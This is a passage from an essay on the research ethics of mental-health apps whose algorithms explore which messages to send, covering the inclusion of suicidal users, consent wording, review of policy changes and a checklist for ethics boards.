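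The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki warns that leaving vulnerable people out of research can worsen their disadvantages. It asks researchers to weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion, and to give vulnerable participants specific support and protection. The Common Rule's requirement that participants be selected fairly can be read the same way.

Excluding people from a trial also doesn't keep them from using the product. Suppose that 5% of a service's users have suicidal thoughts, that its trial excluded all such people, and that 10,000 people sign up after launch. About 500 of them will have suicidal thoughts, and the service will have no data on how its messages affect such people. Their first exposure will come after launch, with less supervision than in a trial and possibly no staff on call. A warning on the download page won't keep many people in distress from signing up.

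There is some direct evidence that including people with suicidal thoughts can go well. In *Exploring the safety of a general digital mental health intervention*, Meyerhoff, Kruzan and colleagues reanalysed an eight-week trial of 14 smartphone apps for depression. Some of the 301 participants had suicidal thoughts when they joined. Their suicidal thoughts decreased during the study, and having them at the start did not weaken the apps' effect on depression. The researchers conclude that general programmes of this kind can be safe for people with suicidal thoughts.

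The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the apps reduced suicidal thoughts, since people who join a study at a low point often improve anyway. The trial was also far too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of the 301 participants had attempted suicide, a rate of 1% would still be plausible, and an even higher rate would be plausible in the smaller group with suicidal thoughts. The reanalysis covers a set of depression apps, so it provides little evidence about an algorithm that tries out confronting exercises.

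Most other trials that include such people will also be too small to rule out rare harm. But these trials can show whether such people keep replying, whether they benefit as much as others and whether their symptoms commonly get worse. A service that has excluded them from its trials launches without any of this information.

Disagreement over whether to include people with suicidal thoughts is easier to handle if a board decides separately whether they can use the service, be monitored, and be included in the algorithm's exploration. They could use the service and have their symptoms monitored, with a clinician available, while the algorithm explores only among crisis responses that clinicians consider equally good. This seems better than excluding them or treating them like everyone else, provided that a clinician can actually respond in a crisis. A team that can't provide this should exclude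 them and state that its results don't apply to them.

### Consent to being experimented on by an algorithm

Under the Common Rule, consent has to cover the purpose of the research, the procedures, any foreseeable risks and the alternatives, and identify which procedures are experimental. The rule doesn't mention algorithms, but it is hard to describe the procedures of an exploring service honestly without mentioning that a program varies the messages in order to learn. A consent form could put it like this:

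> A computer program chooses your daily message. Sometimes it will pick a message partly to find out whether that message works. The message may help you less than another would have, and it could upset you. The program uses your answers to choose messages for you and for other people. You can switch this off at any time and still get messages that our clinicians have chosen.

The last sentence follows from another part of the eCFR text, under which people may refuse or leave without losing benefits they are otherwise entitled to. If a clinic offers the service as part of someone's care, she must therefore have access to a version that doesn't explore, not just a button that deletes her account.

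Agreeing to a company's terms of service usually isn't adequate consent. The Common Rule requires consent to begin with the key information, in a form that helps people decide, and forbids any wording by which participants appear to give up legal rights. Standard terms often put the important information deep in the document and limit the company's liability.

Users can know that a program varies their messages without knowing which messages are trials. This may ease designers' worry that disclosure will spoil the results, as it seemed to at Koko. And if a message comforts people only while they are mistaken about who wrote it, the service can't honestly keep offering that comfort.

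The timing of consent also matters. Older HHS guidance notes that people's capacity to make decisions can fluctuate, and advises against assessing it during periods of heightened vulnerability. A service should therefore not ask someone to join an experiment just after she has written that she wants to die. It could ask when she is calm, and the consent request could cover what should happen if she later goes into crisis. After a crisis, the service should ask again before exploration resumes.

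Where appropriate, participants should also learn about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. The service should tell users if it withdraws a message for causing harm, especially if they received it, but telling them about each day's changes in a bandit's estimates would be pointless.

Reviewers should also consider what participants are asked to give up. Vibe Up's protocol let students continue any treatment they were already receiving but discouraged them from starting a new psychological therapy during the four-week trial. This keeps the effects of new therapy out of the comparison, but it would be bad advice for a severely distressed student who had just reached the top of a waiting list, and a board could reasonably have asked for an exception.

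### When an approved system becomes a different one

Under the Common Rule, researchers have to get the review board's approval before they change a study. A learning algorithm changes its policy every day, so a literal reading of the rule would require a new review every day. It makes more sense for the board to approve how the policy may change, including the list of actions, the limits on their probabilities, the reward and the groups of users. Daily updates that stay within what the board approved then need no new review.

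Changes to the system's limits need ethics review. For minor changes, such as adding another breathing tip for calm users, boards could use a quicker procedure in which the chair or one or more experienced members decide. The full board should review a new reward, because it changes what the algorithm optimizes in every later choice. It should also review proposals to allow a previously barred action for distressed users, admit a sicker group of users, or replace the language model that writes the replies.

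The rule makes an exception for changes that remove an apparent immediate hazard. A clinician can therefore withdraw a message or freeze the algorithm without waiting for the committee to meet, and report the change afterwards.

Continuing review ordinarily takes place at least once a year, and studies that qualify for expedited review usually don't need it. In a year, a service with a 60-day programme could put six successive groups of users through it and update its policy 365 times. Boards may set shorter intervals, and it seems reasonable to ask for one report after the first few dozen users and another at the end of the first 60 days.

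### What a reviewer should ask to see

The table lists what a review board should see before a system explores. "Required" means that the Common Rule, where it applies, demands the item. "Recommended" means that a named source advises it. "Inferred" means that it follows from the evidence on how these algorithms behave, but no rule or source cited here demands it in this form.

| Item | Basis | What a good answer contains |
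|---|---|---|
| Action list | Inferred | Every message the system can send, who approved it and for which risk states. For a chatbot that writes freely, the filters and the results of tests with simulated users |
| Exploration probabilities by risk state | Inferred | The highest and lowest chance of each action for calm, distressed and suicidal users, and the rule for users whose state is unknown |
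| Baseline | Inferred, though the required weighing of risks depends on it | What users would get otherwise, how well they do on it and where the figures come from |
| Prior and its source | Inferred | The starting estimate for each action, whose data or judgement it rests on, and how many users it would take to overturn it |
| Safety monitoring | Required where appropriate | Who looks at which data and how often, including data on people who stop replying |
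| Numerical stopping rules | Inferred | How many events suspend a message, and who can freeze the system without asking anyone |
| Plan for managing risks | Recommended by Arnautovska and Milton | The known risks, with how the team will detect and reduce each one, written into the protocol |
| Crisis cover | Additional safeguards for vulnerable participants are required; this form is inferred | Names, hours and response times, with a test that the alert reaches someone at night |
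| Follow-up after the programme | Recommended by Taher and colleagues' expert panel | A check for people who got worse, including those who left early |
| Consent | Required | Purpose, procedures, risks, alternatives and the right to leave |
| Consent that mentions the algorithm | Inferred from the duty to describe the procedures | A plain statement that a program varies the messages partly to learn, and a way to switch this off |
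| Users' involvement in the design | Recommended by Arnautovska and Milton | What people with experience of the condition said about the risks, and what the team changed as a result |
| Fresh review of changes | Required | A list of changes that need approval first, including any new action or new reward |

Most of the items specific to a learning system are marked "inferred." A team could satisfy the Common Rule's general criteria without telling the board how likely a suicidal user is to receive an untested message. The board can still ask, because it can require changes before approving a study.

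A team should be able to state its exploration limits in a few minutes, because they should already be in the code. A team that can't probably hasn't set any. Crisis cover takes more work and costs money every night, so small teams will be tempted to promise more than they can provide. The board could check by sending a test alert on a Saturday night and timing the reply.

The board can accept a vague prior when every action on the list is mild, because the worst outcome is some wasted messages. It should refuse approval if the action list or stopping rule is missing, or if nobody answers a test alert, at least while the system can explore on anyone who might be suicidal.
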